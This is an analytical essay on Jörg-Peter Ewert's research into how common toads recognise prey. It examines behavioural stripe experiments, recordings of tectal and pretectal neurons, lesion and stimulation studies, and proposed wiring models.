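A toad probably doesn't carry anything like a picture of a worm, although the laboratory names suggest it does. The vertical-movement test is evidence against such a picture, and so is the variety of animals, from woodlice to millipedes, that fit Ewert's category of prey. Toads also ignore or avoid a real, edible ground beetle when an experimenter moves it broadside on, which gives it the wrong relation between shape and movement.

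This relation depends on absolute size as well as the ratio of length to height. Every square has a ratio of one, yet toads hunt a 10-millimetre square more than a 2.5-millimetre one and may flee from a very large one.

Even this fuller rule leaves out some differences that toads can see. If an experimenter keeps presenting the same wormlike dummy, the toad gradually stops responding to it. A second dummy of the same dimensions but with different markings may then trigger hunting at full strength. The toad can evidently tell the two apart, even though both fit the category of prey. Counting how often toads turn towards dummies they haven't seen before might never reveal this ability.

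The later steps of hunting also vary with the prey. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997), who worked outside Ewert's group, note that frogs, like most vertebrates, adjust their feeding movements to the type of prey. Some frogs strike at small, compact prey with the tongue fully extended but seize long prey in their jaws with the tongue only partly out. This is consistent with the stripe experiments, which test whether the toad starts to hunt. But it means that the animal makes other distinctions besides "prey or not prey", and that it uses more information than the relation of length to height.

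### Mechanisms that would produce the same curves

The toad might measure a dummy's length and height, but it could get the same result from timing. In the 1978 experiments, the longest worm took about one second to pass any point in the toad's visual field. The matching antiworm took about a tenth of a second but darkened ten times as many points at once. A nervous system would prefer worms without measuring shape if it responded to long-lasting darkening at a few points and suppressed that response when many points in a column darkened together. It would do so at any speed, because a faster dummy shortens both times by the same proportion. Ewert attributes the distinction to such differences in space and time, but the counts are consistent with either account.

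The falling antiworm curve also has several possible causes. Height might inhibit hunting directly, or it might start an escape response that competes with hunting. A toad that sits still scores zero whether it is ignoring the dummy or wary of it. Counting ducking and jumping as well as turning helps with the largest dummies, but it cannot distinguish these two cases.

Smooth curves could arise even if no toad had a graded response, because each point is an average over 20 toads. If each toad hunted every antiworm below a certain height limit and ignored taller ones, but the limit differed between toads, the average would still fall gradually. Plotting each toad separately would reveal differences between animals, but a single toad's curve could still be smooth if its limit shifted from minute to minute.

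The curves do not identify the mechanism, but they are a demanding test of candidate cells. Such cells must respond more as a worm gets longer, less as an antiworm gets taller, and, among squares, most to those of intermediate size.

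## Recordings from the toad's tectum and pretectum

The stripe experiments describe what a toad hunts precisely enough that experimenters can use the same stripes to search its brain for neurons whose firing matches the toads' response curves. Ewert's group applied this test to three classes of retinal ganglion cell and three classes of neuron in the brain: TH3 in the pretectum, and T5.1 and T5.2 in the tectum.

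Ewert's group applied this test to three classes of retinal ganglion cell and three classes of neuron in the brain: TH3 in the pretectum, and T5.1 and T5.2 in the tectum.

### How the brain cells respond

The brain cells have roughly circular receptive fields, much larger than those of the ganglion cells. A TH3 field is about 46 degrees across, and T5.1 and T5.2 fields are about 27 degrees. At 70 millimetres from the eye, the distance used in the behavioural tests, 27 degrees spans about 34 millimetres, so even the longest stripe, at 25 millimetres, fits inside a tectal cell's field.

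TH3 cells respond mainly to a stripe's height and T5.1 cells mainly to its length. T5.2 cells lie in the same part of the tectum as T5.1 cells and respond to both dimensions. They fire more as a worm gets longer and less as an antiworm gets taller.

Squares help to distinguish these patterns because enlarging a square increases its length and height together. T5.1 cells respond to a growing square much as they do to a lengthening worm. Retinal ganglion cells respond to the square much as they do to an antiworm of the same height. In both cases one dimension of the square largely determines the response. T5.2 cells respond to squares at an intermediate level, as the toads do, which suggests that both dimensions affect their firing.

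A T5.2 cell's receptive field is circular, so it has no long axis to line up with a stripe. Ewert contrasts T5.2 cells with the "simple cells" of the monkey's visual cortex, whose elongated receptive fields each suit a narrow object at one orientation. The monkey needs a very large number of simple cells to cover every orientation in each part of the visual field. A T5.2 cell distinguishes worm from antiworm whichever direction the stripe moves, so the toad can manage with one type of cell and only a few for each part of the field. Ewert thinks the monkey's arrangement is useful for a wider range of tasks.

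Because its receptive field is so large, a single T5.2 cell can locate prey only to within about 3 centimetres at hunting distance, and a toad needs greater precision to hit a woodlouse with its tongue. Ewert suggests that neighbouring cells with overlapping fields together provide it, since prey that excites several of them must lie where their fields overlap.

### The correlation table

In 1978 Ewert and colleagues compared the average curves from 89 neurons with the average turning of 20 toads. They calculated how closely each class's curve matched the toads' curve, with separate scores for antiworms and worms. A perfect match would score 1.

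| Class | Location | Neurons | Antiworm series | Worm series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | Pretectum | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5.1 | Tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5.2 | Tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the experimenters had tested only worms, they would have had no reason to prefer T5.2 to any other class, because the scores were identical at 0.9. They might have chosen TH3, whose cells respond best to shapes that toads leave alone. The antiworm series separates the classes because it contains stimuli that excite many visual cells but that the toad rejects. To find cells that follow an animal's choices, an experimenter needs stimuli that the animal rejects as well as ones it accepts.

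The published antiworm score for TH3 is 0.2, which is odd because toads turn less and TH3 cells fire more as an antiworm gets taller. Ewert and colleagues describe their scores as Pearson correlations, which compare each measurement with the average of its own curve, so two curves that run in opposite directions should give a negative score.

One possible explanation is that the computer compared the curves without first subtracting their averages. Turns and firing rates are never negative, so that calculation could not produce a score below zero. In an invented example, toads make 20, 12, 6, 2 and 1 turns a minute towards five antiworms of increasing height, while a pretectal cell fires 2, 6, 14, 20 and 22 spikes a second. The Pearson correlation, which subtracts the averages, is −0.98. Without that subtraction, the score is 0.32, much closer to the published one.

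If this explanation is right, the worm scores contain even less information than they seem to. Suppose that toads make 20, 25, 30, 33 and 34 turns towards worms of increasing length, and that a cell fires 10 spikes a second to all of them. The cell would score 0.98 even though it is insensitive to length. A score of 0.9 for every class might then show little more than that all the cells respond to worms. T5.2 should still score highest on the antiworm series, because Ewert and colleagues report that its firing falls continuously as height increases, as does the toads' turning.

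### How far the match can be trusted

Each curve has only five points, so the gap between R2 at 0.8 and T5.2 at 0.9 is weak evidence without the contrast value D. Averaging may also hide differences between cells, since the mean curve of eighteen T5.2 neurons could be one that no single neuron follows. Ewert and colleagues acknowledge that individual T5.2 neurons may have other properties that nobody had yet measured.

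The way the group sorted tectal cells also favours a good match. T5.2 cells differ from T5.1 cells mainly because their firing falls as an antiworm gets taller. If experimenters class cells by that response, the class average will also fall, and so resemble the toads' curve. The existence of such cells is a real result, since the experimenters might have found none. But the sorting makes the 0.9 less surprising than it looks, and it matters whether T5.2 is a separate type or one end of a continuous range. Ewert and colleagues say that statistical analyses support two distinct populations, and refer readers to a companion paper by Wietersheim and Ewert, *Neurons of the toad's (Bufo bufo L.) visual system*.

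Unlike the toads that hunted, the toads in the recordings were also paralysed with a drug, and the stripes passed them at 7.6 degrees a second instead of 20. The difference in speed probably matters little, since the group found that the preferences of both the toads and the cells changed little between 5 and 20 degrees a second.

The difference in distance is a bigger problem for the comparison. The stripes passed 70 millimetres from the hunting toads but 250 millimetres from the paralysed ones. Cells in a paralysed toad respond to visual angle, so the experimenters matched the angles. The starting square covered 2 degrees for both groups, so it was 2.5 millimetres wide for the hunting toads and nearly 9 millimetres wide for the paralysed ones. The longest stripes measured 25 millimetres and almost 90 millimetres. A hunting toad would treat these as different objects because it judges real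 size. The comparison therefore assumes that the toad's visual system converts angles into sizes before the animal acts. Ewert and colleagues stated this assumption but had no quantitative data on how the conversion might work.

Toads hunt both squares and worms, so a cell with a graded preference matches their behaviour better than a cell that fired only to worms would. The failure to find a neuron specific to worms therefore does not weaken the case for T5.2, but it does count against the idea that the toad has a single cell whose firing means "worm" and nothing else.

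### Recordings from toads that can hunt

In *Antwort von retinalen Ganglienzellen bei freibeweglichen Kröten (Bufo bufo L.)*, Ewert and Borchers (1974) developed a miniature headpiece that could record the spikes of single neurons in a toad that was free to hunt. They began with the retina, and asked whether ganglion cells that respond to dimming also fire when the toad closes its eye. Ewert's bibliography, *Neuroethology / Neurobiology*, lists a 1978 paper on this question. According to its title, on-off cells give no off response when the eye closes, possibly because of a command from the brain. Researchers could not have found this in a paralysed toad, because it cannot close its eyes.

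The group later used an improved method to record from T5.2 cells during hunting. In one experiment that Ewert describes, a worm entered a cell's receptive field at the side of the toad's visual field. The cell's firing rate climbed steeply, which Ewert calls a "warming-up", and the toad began to turn towards the worm shortly after the rate peaked. The cell continued to fire moderately during the turn.

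Another T5.2 cell had its receptive field in front of the toad. When a worm moved past close by, the cell's firing rose rapidly and the toad snapped. The cell fell silent as soon as the snap began and fired a few spikes afterwards. Those last spikes show that the snap had not knocked the electrode away from the cell.

Schürg-Pfeiffer, in *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* (1989), reports the same pattern for T5.2 neurons generally. They fire before the toad turns or snaps, stay active during the turn and go silent during the snap. She interprets the difference as feedback from the motor system, but the silence might have a visual cause, because the image of the prey also changes abruptly when the toad lunges.

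Firing before the turn is not enough alone to distinguish T5.2 from other cells that receive the same visual input. The toad has to see the worm before turning towards it, so even ganglion cells in the eye may fire before the turn.

Changes in the stimulus's shape and the toad's attention provide better evidence. When the experimenters turned the stripe into an antiworm of the same size, the T5.2 cell fired only one or two spikes and the toad sat motionless. When the toad was inattentive and ignored a worm, the cell fired only weakly, with no warming-up, even though a worm normally triggers hunting. It still fired more to the worm than to the antiworm.

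This combination suggests that one influence on the cell determines which shape it prefers and another determines how strongly it fires. The second depends on more than momentary attention, since T5.2 cells also respond very weakly in toads that have just eaten their fill and in hungry toads during the mating season. The firing therefore depends on both the stimulus and the toad's readiness to hunt, so a single cell's firing rate is not always enough to distinguish a poor match for prey from a good match seen by an uninterested toad.

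### Real size and visual angle

In the recordings from moving toads, the experimenters moved a square in a circle around the toad and varied its width and distance. The responses of retinal ganglion cells depended on the angle the square covered in the toad's visual field, but those of tectal cells depended on its real size.

A 10-millimetre square at 70 millimetres and a 20-millimetre square at 140 millimetres both cover about 8 degrees, so a ganglion cell tuned to visual angle responds similarly to both. A tectal cell in a moving toad distinguishes them and, within limits, responds similarly to the 10-millimetre square at either distance. Hunting toads do the same. This match with behaviour, which the correlation scores could not show, makes T5.2 cells better candidates than R2 cells.

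Paralysis may make tectal cells follow visual angle by depriving the toad of information about distance. Toads can judge distance with one eye. According to Ewert, the cues they might use include lens focusing and motion parallax, in which nearer things shift more across the retina when the viewer moves. Paralysis could remove both. The finding supports the assumption that the toad's visual system converts angles into sizes, but it does not repeat the 1978 comparison with moving toads and a full series of stripes.

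T5.2 cells match the toad's behaviour in two further ways. The toad responds to the leading end of a black worm but the trailing end of a white one, and Ewert reports that T5.2 responses reflect this switch better than other cells' responses do. R3 cells also show it to some extent, so the retina may supply part of the signal. A stationary patterned background makes moving prey easier to pick out, both for the toad and in T5.2 responses. Each additional match makes coincidence less likely, but all of them are still correlations.

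### The dispute with the Grüssers

The physiologists Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls, who had rejected the idea of a prey detector in the frog's retina, also recorded from the tectum. By Ewert's account, they found several types of visual cell there, some with complex responses and some that also responded to touch on the skin, but none that seemed suited to recognising prey. In their 1976 review they concluded that if neither retinal nor tectal neurons could act as "master units" for recognising prey or predators, researchers would have to find another way to connect neurons with behaviour.

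In 1978 Ewert and colleagues replied that the review had misdescribed their evidence. According to the review, Ewert's main argument was that the responses of both T5.1 and T5.2 cells to stimuli of different areas closely matched the toads' hunting. Ewert and colleagues said they had never claimed a match for T5.1, and that the main evidence for T5.2 came from stripes that grew in only one direction.

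The correction about T5.1 matters most because anyone who thought both classes were supposed to match the behaviour could reject the whole argument by showing that T5.1 does not. In Ewert's account, that mismatch is expected.

Ewert also attributes the different results to the choice of animal. The Grüssers had recorded from frogs, and the preference for worms over antiworms is weaker in water frogs than in common toads. If selective cells underlie the preference, a frog with a weak preference might have fewer of them, or less selective ones. Both groups could then have reported their recordings correctly. This explanation can be tested by checking whether species with more selective behaviour also have more selective tectal cells. Ewert's group later studied other species, including the common frog, *Rana temporaria*, and the fire salamander.

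The disagreement is partly about how much a single neuron has to do in recognising prey. The Grüssers were looking for a "master unit". Ewert and colleagues suggested only that T5.2 cells might belong to a "master system" that recognises prey and commands the turn, and they warned that the complete system might be more complex than their results showed. Neither side claimed to have found one cell that could recognise prey by itself.

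Ewert and the Grüssers disagreed more deeply about whether recognition comes before action. The Grüssers held that it does not, a view Ewert traces to the American philosopher and psychologist William James. He connects it with what psychologists now call common coding, the theory that perception and action share a representation and that acting is itself a way of perceiving. Ewert accepts that perception leads to action through a coded link, but argues that in the toad this link runs in only one direction.

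T5.2 cells fire before a turn, which supports Ewert's view, but the recordings from paralysed toads are stronger evidence. These toads could not turn, approach or snap, yet their T5.2 cells still responded differently to worm and antiworm, so the difference cannot depend on making hunting movements at the time. The Grüssers could reply that telling two stripes apart counts as recognising prey only once the toad uses the signal to hunt. Recordings cannot settle this, because they do not show what the rest of the brain does with the cells' output.

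## Lesions, electrical stimulation and training in toads

Recording from cells alone could not show what hunting depends on, so Ewert's group also destroyed some parts of the toad's brain, electrically stimulated others, gave toads a drug and trained them to take food from a hand.

### Toads without a pretectum

In experiments that Ewert described in 1974, his group removed the pretectum and the neighbouring part of the thalamus but left the tectum undamaged. The toads then turned towards anything that moved, and they no longer fled. An intact toad turns away from a square more than 30 degrees across (about 4 centimetres wide at a distance of 7 centimetres), but these toads turned towards such objects as if they were prey. Ewert also tested them with horizontal bars, vertical bars and bars with an upright piece, and concluded that they could not tell relevant shapes from irrelevant ones.

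Neither Ewert's 1974 article nor his later summary gives the number of toads in these experiments or the variation between them. The effect was evidently large, since it reversed the toads' response to an enemy, but neither account shows how reliably it occurs.

When the experimenters removed the pretectum on one side, the toad hunted indiscriminately throughout the visual field of the opposite eye. After a small lesion, it did so only in the part of the field that corresponds to the damaged part of the pretectal map. A general change in hunger or fear should affect the toad's behaviour wherever the stimulus appears, so it cannot explain a loss of selectivity in only one part of the visual field.

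The loss of escape is harder to interpret. The pretectum might be needed to produce escape, or an unrestrained urge to hunt might suppress it. Removing the tectum helps a little to distinguish these explanations, because a toad without a tectum neither hunts nor flees, so hunting cannot be what prevents it from fleeing. Ewert takes this result as evidence that the tectum sends signals to the pretectum that contribute to escape.

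Pretectal damage has other effects too. Toads with these lesions try to catch objects whose images move across the retina only because the toad itself has moved. They can no longer judge distance, and they collide with a fence between them and their prey, whereas an intact toad would walk around it. The pretectum evidently does more than restrict what a toad treats as prey. Poor distance vision could make a toad misjudge an object's real size, but it could not explain why the toad confuses worm with antiworm, because the two are the same size.

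Ewert reports that toads recover some of their lost selectivity, and that the speed and accuracy of recovery depend on the extent of the lesion. Surviving pretectal cells might take over, or the tectum might adjust to the missing input. The lesions therefore show what selectivity depends on soon after the damage, but they do not rule out other neural arrangements that could support it.

### One neuron before and after the lesion

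The most direct evidence comes from a freely moving toad with two electrodes in its brain. One recorded from a T5.2 cell in the tectum, and the other could pass current to destroy the tissue around its tip in the pretectum on the same side.

The experimenters used a 2.5 by 20 millimetre strip. Before the lesion, both the cell and the toad responded to the strip when it was presented as a worm, but hardly at all when it was presented as an antiworm. After the lesion, Ewert reports, the same cell fired a very strong burst in response to the antiworm, and the toad turned towards it as well.

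If experimenters record from some cells in intact toads and other cells in operated ones, they may sample different kinds of cell. Recording from the same cell before and after the lesion avoids this problem. Here the strip was also the same, and the cell still fired before the toad turned. But one neuron is not enough to establish how often the lesion has this effect.

An earlier experiment used a knife cut to separate the pretectum from the tectum and recorded from T5.1 and T5.2 cells. After the cut, T5.2 cells responded much like T5.1 cells, with both classes firing more as the stimulus grew.

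Lesions made with a knife or a burning current also damage axons passing through the area. Some of these axons may connect the tectum with the forebrain or carry signals from the eye, and damage to them might have caused the loss of selectivity. Ewert's group therefore used kainic acid, which kills neurons by overexciting them but spares passing axons. The toads and their tectal cells showed the same changes as after the earlier lesions, so the death of pretectal cells explains the loss of selectivity much better than damage to passing axons does. However, the acid does not kill TH3 cells selectively, so the experiment does not show which pretectal cells are responsible.

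Toads still hunt after these lesions, so their tendency to hunt cannot originate in the pretectum. The lesions remove a restriction on that tendency. With input from the eye, the tectum can start a hunt in response to almost any moving object, and which objects the toad treats as prey depends on inhibition from outside the tectum.

### Selective inhibition or an overexcitable tectum?

The lesion might instead make the whole tectum overexcitable, so that any moving object triggers hunting. In that case, the pretectum would only keep the tectum quiet enough for some other mechanism to tell worm from antiworm.

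Several observations are consistent with this. After the lesion, the T5.2 cell in the moving toad fired even at rest, and its receptive field grew. Tectal cells also began responding to large moving textures that had not affected them before. Drugs can have a similar effect without a lesion. When Ewert's group applied curare to part of the tectal surface, toads hunted excessively in the matching part of the visual field. Ewert holds that excitation would build up and spread through the tectum if nothing inhibited it.

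The toad's behaviour alone cannot show whether a lesion has made its cells less selective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell fires 30 spikes a second to a worm and 5 to an antiworm, and that the toad turns when the rate passes 15. If a lesion multiplies every response by four, the rates become 120 and 20, and the toad hunts both, although the cell's contrast value D is still 25/35, or 0.71. In the recordings, however, the cells lose their selectivity too, which rules out a simple multiplication of their responses.

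A lesion that added the same amount to every response would lower D. Adding 40 spikes to each rate in the example gives 70 and 45, and D falls to 0.22. But adding a constant to both rates, or multiplying both by a positive constant, cannot change which of two stimuli excites the cell more. An intact T5.2 cell fires most to squares of intermediate size and less to larger ones, but after the knife cut, firing rose with stimulus size. The inhibition that the cut removed must therefore have grown with the stimulus, turning a rising curve into one that peaks and falls.

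This is good evidence that overexcitability isn't the whole explanation, although both effects probably occur. Some inhibition also arises within the tectum, and the lesion might disrupt it indirectly. That would make the pretectum's role supportive instead of selective. The simpler account is that the pretectum supplies the selective inhibition itself, since it contains cells that respond to height and stimulating it suppresses T5.2 responses.

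The receptive field grew in the toad that was free to move, but stayed at about 27 degrees after the knife cut. This difference has not been explained, but it may have arisen because the two experiments damaged the brain in different ways. The knife-cut result shows that a cell can lose its selectivity without responding to a larger part of the visual field.

### Stimulating the tectum and the pretectum

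Electrical stimulation supports the same division between the two regions. Ewert used implanted electrodes to deliver trains of pulses to freely moving toads. With no prey present, stimulating a point in the tectum made the toad turn towards the place that point represents on the tectal map, or snap if that place was just in front of it.

Stimulating the thalamus and pretectum produced protective movements instead. Depending on the site, the toad closed its eyelids, ducked, turned away, tilted its body or sprang away in apparent panic. Many of these responses began from the same stance, with the legs planted firmly on one side of the body and drawn in on the other. Escape disappears when the pretectum is missing and appears when it is stimulated, and together these results are stronger evidence that the pretectum contributes to escape than either is alone.

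Electrical stimulation of the tectum can trigger a sequence of movements in which a toad turns, snaps and then wipes its mouth, although it has caught nothing. Ewert saw similar behavior without electrical stimulation. If the experimenter removed a dummy at the instant the toad fixated it with both eyes, the toad still snapped, gulped and wiped its mouth. Once the last part of the sequence has started, it can evidently run to the end without prey.

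The current may not work by exciting T5.2 cells, even though they lie near the electrode and normally fire before a turn. Ewert found that a threatening object disrupts a toad's natural turn towards prey but not a turn evoked by current. If the current simply made T5.2 cells fire as they do for a worm, the threat should still inhibit them through the pretectum. Either the current overpowers that inhibition, or it acts later in the pathway, such as on axons that lead to the motor centres.

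T5.2 cells are also just one of at least seven types of tectal neuron that send axons to the motor regions of the hindbrain. Spikes can travel backwards along an axon, so Ewert's group was able to show which tectal cells project to the medulla by stimulating the medulla and recording the spikes that arrived in the tectum. For the same reason, current in the tectum can excite cells whose bodies lie elsewhere but whose axons end there.

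Nor can stimulation reveal how the toad recognises prey, because the current produces the movement without any shape to recognise.

### The striatum and attention

Stimulating the striatum, in the forebrain, can make an inattentive toad hunt, but only if prey is already in view. Stimulating the tectum triggers hunting movements even in an empty arena.

The difference makes sense if the striatum lifts the pretectum's inhibition of the tectum, as Ewert supposes. With no prey in view, the tectum receives little visual excitation, so lifting the inhibition would have little effect. Damage to the striatum would leave the inhibition at full strength, which would explain why toads with this damage ignore prey.

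Destroying both the striatum and the pretectum in the same toad would test this account. The striatal damage should no longer matter, because no pretectal inhibition would remain for the striatum to lift. The toad should hunt again, but indiscriminately. If it still ignored prey, the striatum must support hunting in some other way.

Ewert's descriptions of the striatum differ in emphasis. *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* lists its connections with the pretectum and tectum among those that determine what the toad recognises and where it locates prey. The review also attributes sensitivity to the toad's internal state to a circuit that involves the medial pallium. Ewert's later summary describes the striatum as mainly responsible for attention. These descriptions are compatible if the striatum influences attention through the pretectal cells that also shape recognition, but in that case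 attention and recognition are not handled by separate parts of the brain.

### Pursuing prey and snapping at it

A drug can affect a toad's readiness to turn towards prey differently from its readiness to snap at it. Glagow and Ewert (1999), in *Apomorphine Alters Prey-Catching Patterns in the Common Toad*, gave toads apomorphine, which activates dopamine receptors. Their earlier work had shown that rising doses made toads turn towards prey less and snap at it more. At 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, most turning had disappeared and snapping had peaked. Toads that had been pursuing prey now sat still and waited for it to come within reach.

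The main experiment used toads that reacted about 20 times in 30 seconds to a prey dummy, a black bar measuring 4 by 28 millimetres. Eleven toads without the drug often turned towards the worm but snapped little. Thirteen toads given the drug snapped vigorously but did not turn. Another ten toads given the drug were shown the bar as an antiworm and hardly snapped at all.

Apomorphine greatly changed how these last ten toads hunted, but they still distinguished worm from antiworm. Pretectal lesions have nearly the opposite effect, leaving toads able to pursue prey but unable to tell the two apart.

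Glagow and Ewert also mapped activity across the toads' brains. They injected a radioactive form of glucose, which builds up in active tissue, and measured it after a 45-minute session. Two small control groups, six toads given apomorphine and five not given it, saw no moving dummy. In toads given apomorphine, activity fell in the ventral striatum and the middle layers of the tectum, both of which contribute to turning. It rose in the hindbrain regions that produce the snap.

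The fall in striatal activity fits Ewert's account, since a less active striatum should leave more inhibition on the tectum. But 32 of the 41 structures examined became more active, and 8 less active. When a drug changes almost the whole brain, a map of the changes cannot show which one matters. Some changes may result from the behaviour, because a toad that snaps more uses its tongue muscles more. The method also adds up activity over the whole session, so it cannot show whether a change came before or after the snapping.

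### Mating and the seasons

During the mating season, the toad responds mainly to possible mates, whose size lies between that of large prey and small enemies. Ewert reports that the thresholds for both hunting and escape are high at this time. An increase in pretectal inhibition alone does not easily explain this, because it should reduce hunting but leave escape unchanged or make it more likely. The mating season must affect the two behaviours in some other way, perhaps by acting on the motor centres as well.

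Season affects the retina too. In summer, toads hunt white dummies on a black background more than black dummies on a white one. In autumn and winter the preference reverses, and toads hunt less overall. Ewert found a matching shift in the retina's R2 cells. In summer, R2 cells covering the lower half of the visual field respond more to white objects, while those covering the upper half respond more to black ones. In winter, this pattern reverses.

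Ewert suggests that the summer pattern suits a toad hunting at twilight, when prey on the ground is often paler than its background and prey above is often darker. He also speculates that signals from the brain reverse the pattern before hibernation, which would make prey harder to see and help stop the toad hunting. The evidence for this is only that the pattern and the toad's hunting change at the same time of year. If Ewert is right, the toad's readiness to hunt depends partly on what its eyes send to the brain, so recordings from ganglion cells in July and December would not be interchangeable.

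### Hand-feeding

Ewert chose toads for these experiments partly because they are hard to condition, so his group could test the same animal many times without altering its innate responses. His laboratory later found that one simple kind of training does alter these responses.

In hand-feeding, the experimenter repeatedly offers a toad a mealworm, so the toad sees a small moving worm together with a large moving hand. After training, the toad hunts large moving objects that it would once have avoided, including the hand. It also becomes worse at telling wormlike dummies from other shapes. Training therefore broadens the toad's whole category of prey, rather than just adding the hand to it.

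Ewert then reports that when the experimenters inactivated the rear part of the ventromedial pallium, in the forebrain, the effects of training disappeared and the original preference for worms returned. His bibliography lists the lesion study as Ewert, Dinges and Finkenstädt (1994).

The toad's original preference must have survived training in some form, with the pallium overriding it. If training had permanently changed the connections that distinguish worm from antiworm, the toad would have continued to hunt hands after losing this part of the pallium. Ewert proposes that the trained pallium acts through the thalamus to reduce pretectal inhibition of the tectum. This would explain why a trained toad resembles one with a pretectal lesion, but his evidence for the route is indirect and comes mainly from maps of glucose use.

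The same bibliography lists a 1993 paper by Dinges and Ewert on the transfer of visual memory between the eyes. Such transfer would fit with the memory being stored in the forebrain. Each eye projects mainly to the tectum and pretectum on the opposite side, so a change in those areas on only one side would have little effect on how the toad responds to what it sees with the other eye.

Alternatively, hand-feeding may simply make toads tame. A toad that has stopped fearing large objects might snap at them without any change in what it treats as prey, and damage to the pallium might restore the fear. The loss of discrimination between smaller shapes is some evidence against this explanation. A better test would use antiworms too small to frighten an untrained toad. If trained toads hunted these more than untrained toads did, a loss of fear would be an unlikely explanation.

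### Habituation

A toad that has stopped responding to a familiar wormlike dummy may still hunt one with different markings. This loss of response, called habituation, is also specific to place, so the toad will respond again if the same dummy appears elsewhere in its visual field.

Wang and Ewert (1992), in *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)*, used a pool of 200 toads to measure the effect of changing the pattern. They used toads that turned towards a standard prey dummy 20 to 40 times in the first minute. They showed each toad one wormlike pattern until it turned fewer than three times in a minute, then immediately replaced the pattern with another. They tested each order of presentation on ten toads.

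The patterns drew about the same amount of hunting at first, but they differed in how well they revived hunting in toads that had habituated to another pattern. One comparison used a triangle and its mirror image, both 20 millimetres long and 5 millimetres high. Earlier work with black triangles on a white background had shown that the first triangle could revive hunting in toads that had habituated to its mirror image. Wang and Ewert found the reverse with white triangles on black. None of the toads that had habituated to the mirror image responded to the first triangle. Toads that had habituated to the first triangle showed a clear recovery when they saw the mirror image.

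A large version of the first triangle revived hunting after a small one had lost its effect, but the small one did not revive it after the large one. The small first triangle did, however, revive hunting after the large mirror image. The toads therefore distinguished both size and pattern, and a favoured pattern could outweigh a difference in size.

These results rule out tired muscles as the cause of habituation, because the toad can still turn vigorously towards a new pattern. They also make it unlikely that all the T5.2 cells have simply stopped responding to wormlike objects. Habituation must therefore involve a process that distinguishes between patterns within the prey category. Wang and Ewert attribute this process to a system separate from the pretectal and tectal one that sets the broad category, and Ewert reports that the ventromedial pallium plays an important part in it. Wang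 and Ewert concluded that the response to a new pattern depends on a separate process and does not simply undo the habituation.

A toad can be unwilling to hunt one wormlike dummy and, at the same moment, eager to hunt another, so its readiness to hunt depends on more than its overall appetite.

### Where the drive lies

The toad's drive to hunt in response to specific cues depends on more than one brain structure. The tectum is necessary for it, and activity there can produce the hunting movements. But the tectum alone does not determine which objects trigger them, and a toad with an intact tectum ignores prey if its striatum is damaged.

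Selectivity and readiness to hunt can change separately. A toad with a pretectal lesion is ready to hunt but no longer selective. When a toad is inattentive, its T5.2 cells still respond best to the worm, but it does not hunt. An experimenter who knows only that a lesion stopped a toad from hunting therefore cannot tell whether the lesion impaired selectivity or readiness.

The influences on selectivity and readiness nevertheless seem to meet in the pretectum. In Ewert's account, the striatum makes a toad attentive by reducing pretectal inhibition, and hand-feeding widens the prey category in the same way. But destroying the pretectum removes this inhibition completely and abolishes selectivity. If the striatum does act by reducing the inhibition, it must either remove only part of it or act on pretectal cells that contribute little to selectivity.

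If the first possibility is right, a more eager toad should be less particular about what it hunts. Ewert reports that the boundary of the prey category shifts with motivation, which is consistent with this. A direct test would be to stimulate the striatum with increasing current while a toad watches an antiworm. If the striatum lifts the same inhibition that makes the toad reject antiworms, a strong enough current should make the toad hunt it.

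## The wiring of the toad's prey circuit and models of it

Damage to the pretectum makes a toad hunt almost anything that moves, but a lesion cannot show which pretectal cells restrain the tectum or where their axons end. Ewert proposed a wiring scheme in 1974 and has kept its main features since. In this scheme, T5.2 cells are excited by T5.1 cells, which respond mainly to a stripe's length, and inhibited by TH3 cells, which respond mainly to the stripe's height. The T5.2 cells send their output to the hindbrain. The evidence for these links varies in strength, partly because an axon running from one region to another could excite or inhibit almost any cell it meets there.

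### Following the axons

Intracellular staining lets an experimenter match a cell's responses to its shape. The experimenter inserts an electrode into one neuron, moves stripes through its receptive field to identify its class, and then injects a dye, which was cobalt-lysine in the work by Ewert's group, that spreads through the cell. The T5.2 cell they stained was pyramidal. Its body lay in the deeper part of the tectum, its dendrites reached up towards the layers where the axons from the eye end, and they could trace its axon towards the medulla oblongata. One stained T5.1 cell was pear-shaped, and its dendrites crossed the layers where R2, R3 and R4 axons end. Another T5.1 cell had branches better suited to contacting its neighbours. These shapes allow the connections Ewert proposed, but a dendrite can pass through a layer without forming synapses with every kind of axon there.

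In retrograde tracing, axon endings take up the enzyme horseradish peroxidase. The axon carries it back to the cell body, where a chemical reaction makes it visible. Ewert's group applied the enzyme to the motor centres for the jaw and tongue muscles and found labelled cells in the part of the tectum where an electric current makes the toad snap. This shows where the cells' axons end, but not what the cells responded to when the toad was alive.

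Antidromic stimulation supplies that information because the experimenter first identifies a tectal cell by its responses to stripes, then stimulates the medulla to send spikes backwards along the cell's axon. But the current might instead excite another axon that leads to the tectum and makes the cell fire through a synapse. The collision test distinguishes the two cases.

For this test, the experimenter waits for the cell to fire by itself and stimulates the medulla immediately afterwards. The cell's own spike is then travelling down the axon as the artificial spike travels up. Each leaves a stretch of membrane behind it that briefly cannot fire, so the two spikes cancel when they meet. If a spike takes time L to travel the axon, and the axon needs time r to recover, the artificial spike should fail to arrive whenever

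time between the cell's own spike and the stimulus < L + r

If L is 6 milliseconds and r is 1 millisecond, a stimulus 5 milliseconds after the cell's own spike should produce no returning spike, but a stimulus 10 milliseconds after it should produce one. A spike that reached the cell through a synapse would not disappear this way, because it would not have to travel up the same axon.

With this method Ewert's group showed that T5.2 cells and several other classes of tectal cells send axons to the medulla. When they stimulated the tectum instead, they showed that TH3 and TH4 cells in the pretectum send axons to the tectum on the same side. TH4 cells respond to large moving objects over a much wider area than TH3 cells do.

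| Proposed link | Most direct evidence | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| T5.2 to the hindbrain | A stained axon, and returning spikes that pass the collision test | Which hindbrain cells it contacts |
| TH3 to the tectum | Returning spikes after stimulation of the tectum | Which tectal cells it contacts |
| TH3 inhibits T5.2 | The effects of pretectal lesions and stimulation | That TH3 cells do this themselves, and directly |
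| T5.1 excites T5.2 | The shapes of the cells, and the resemblance between their responses once the pretectum is cut off | The connection itself |

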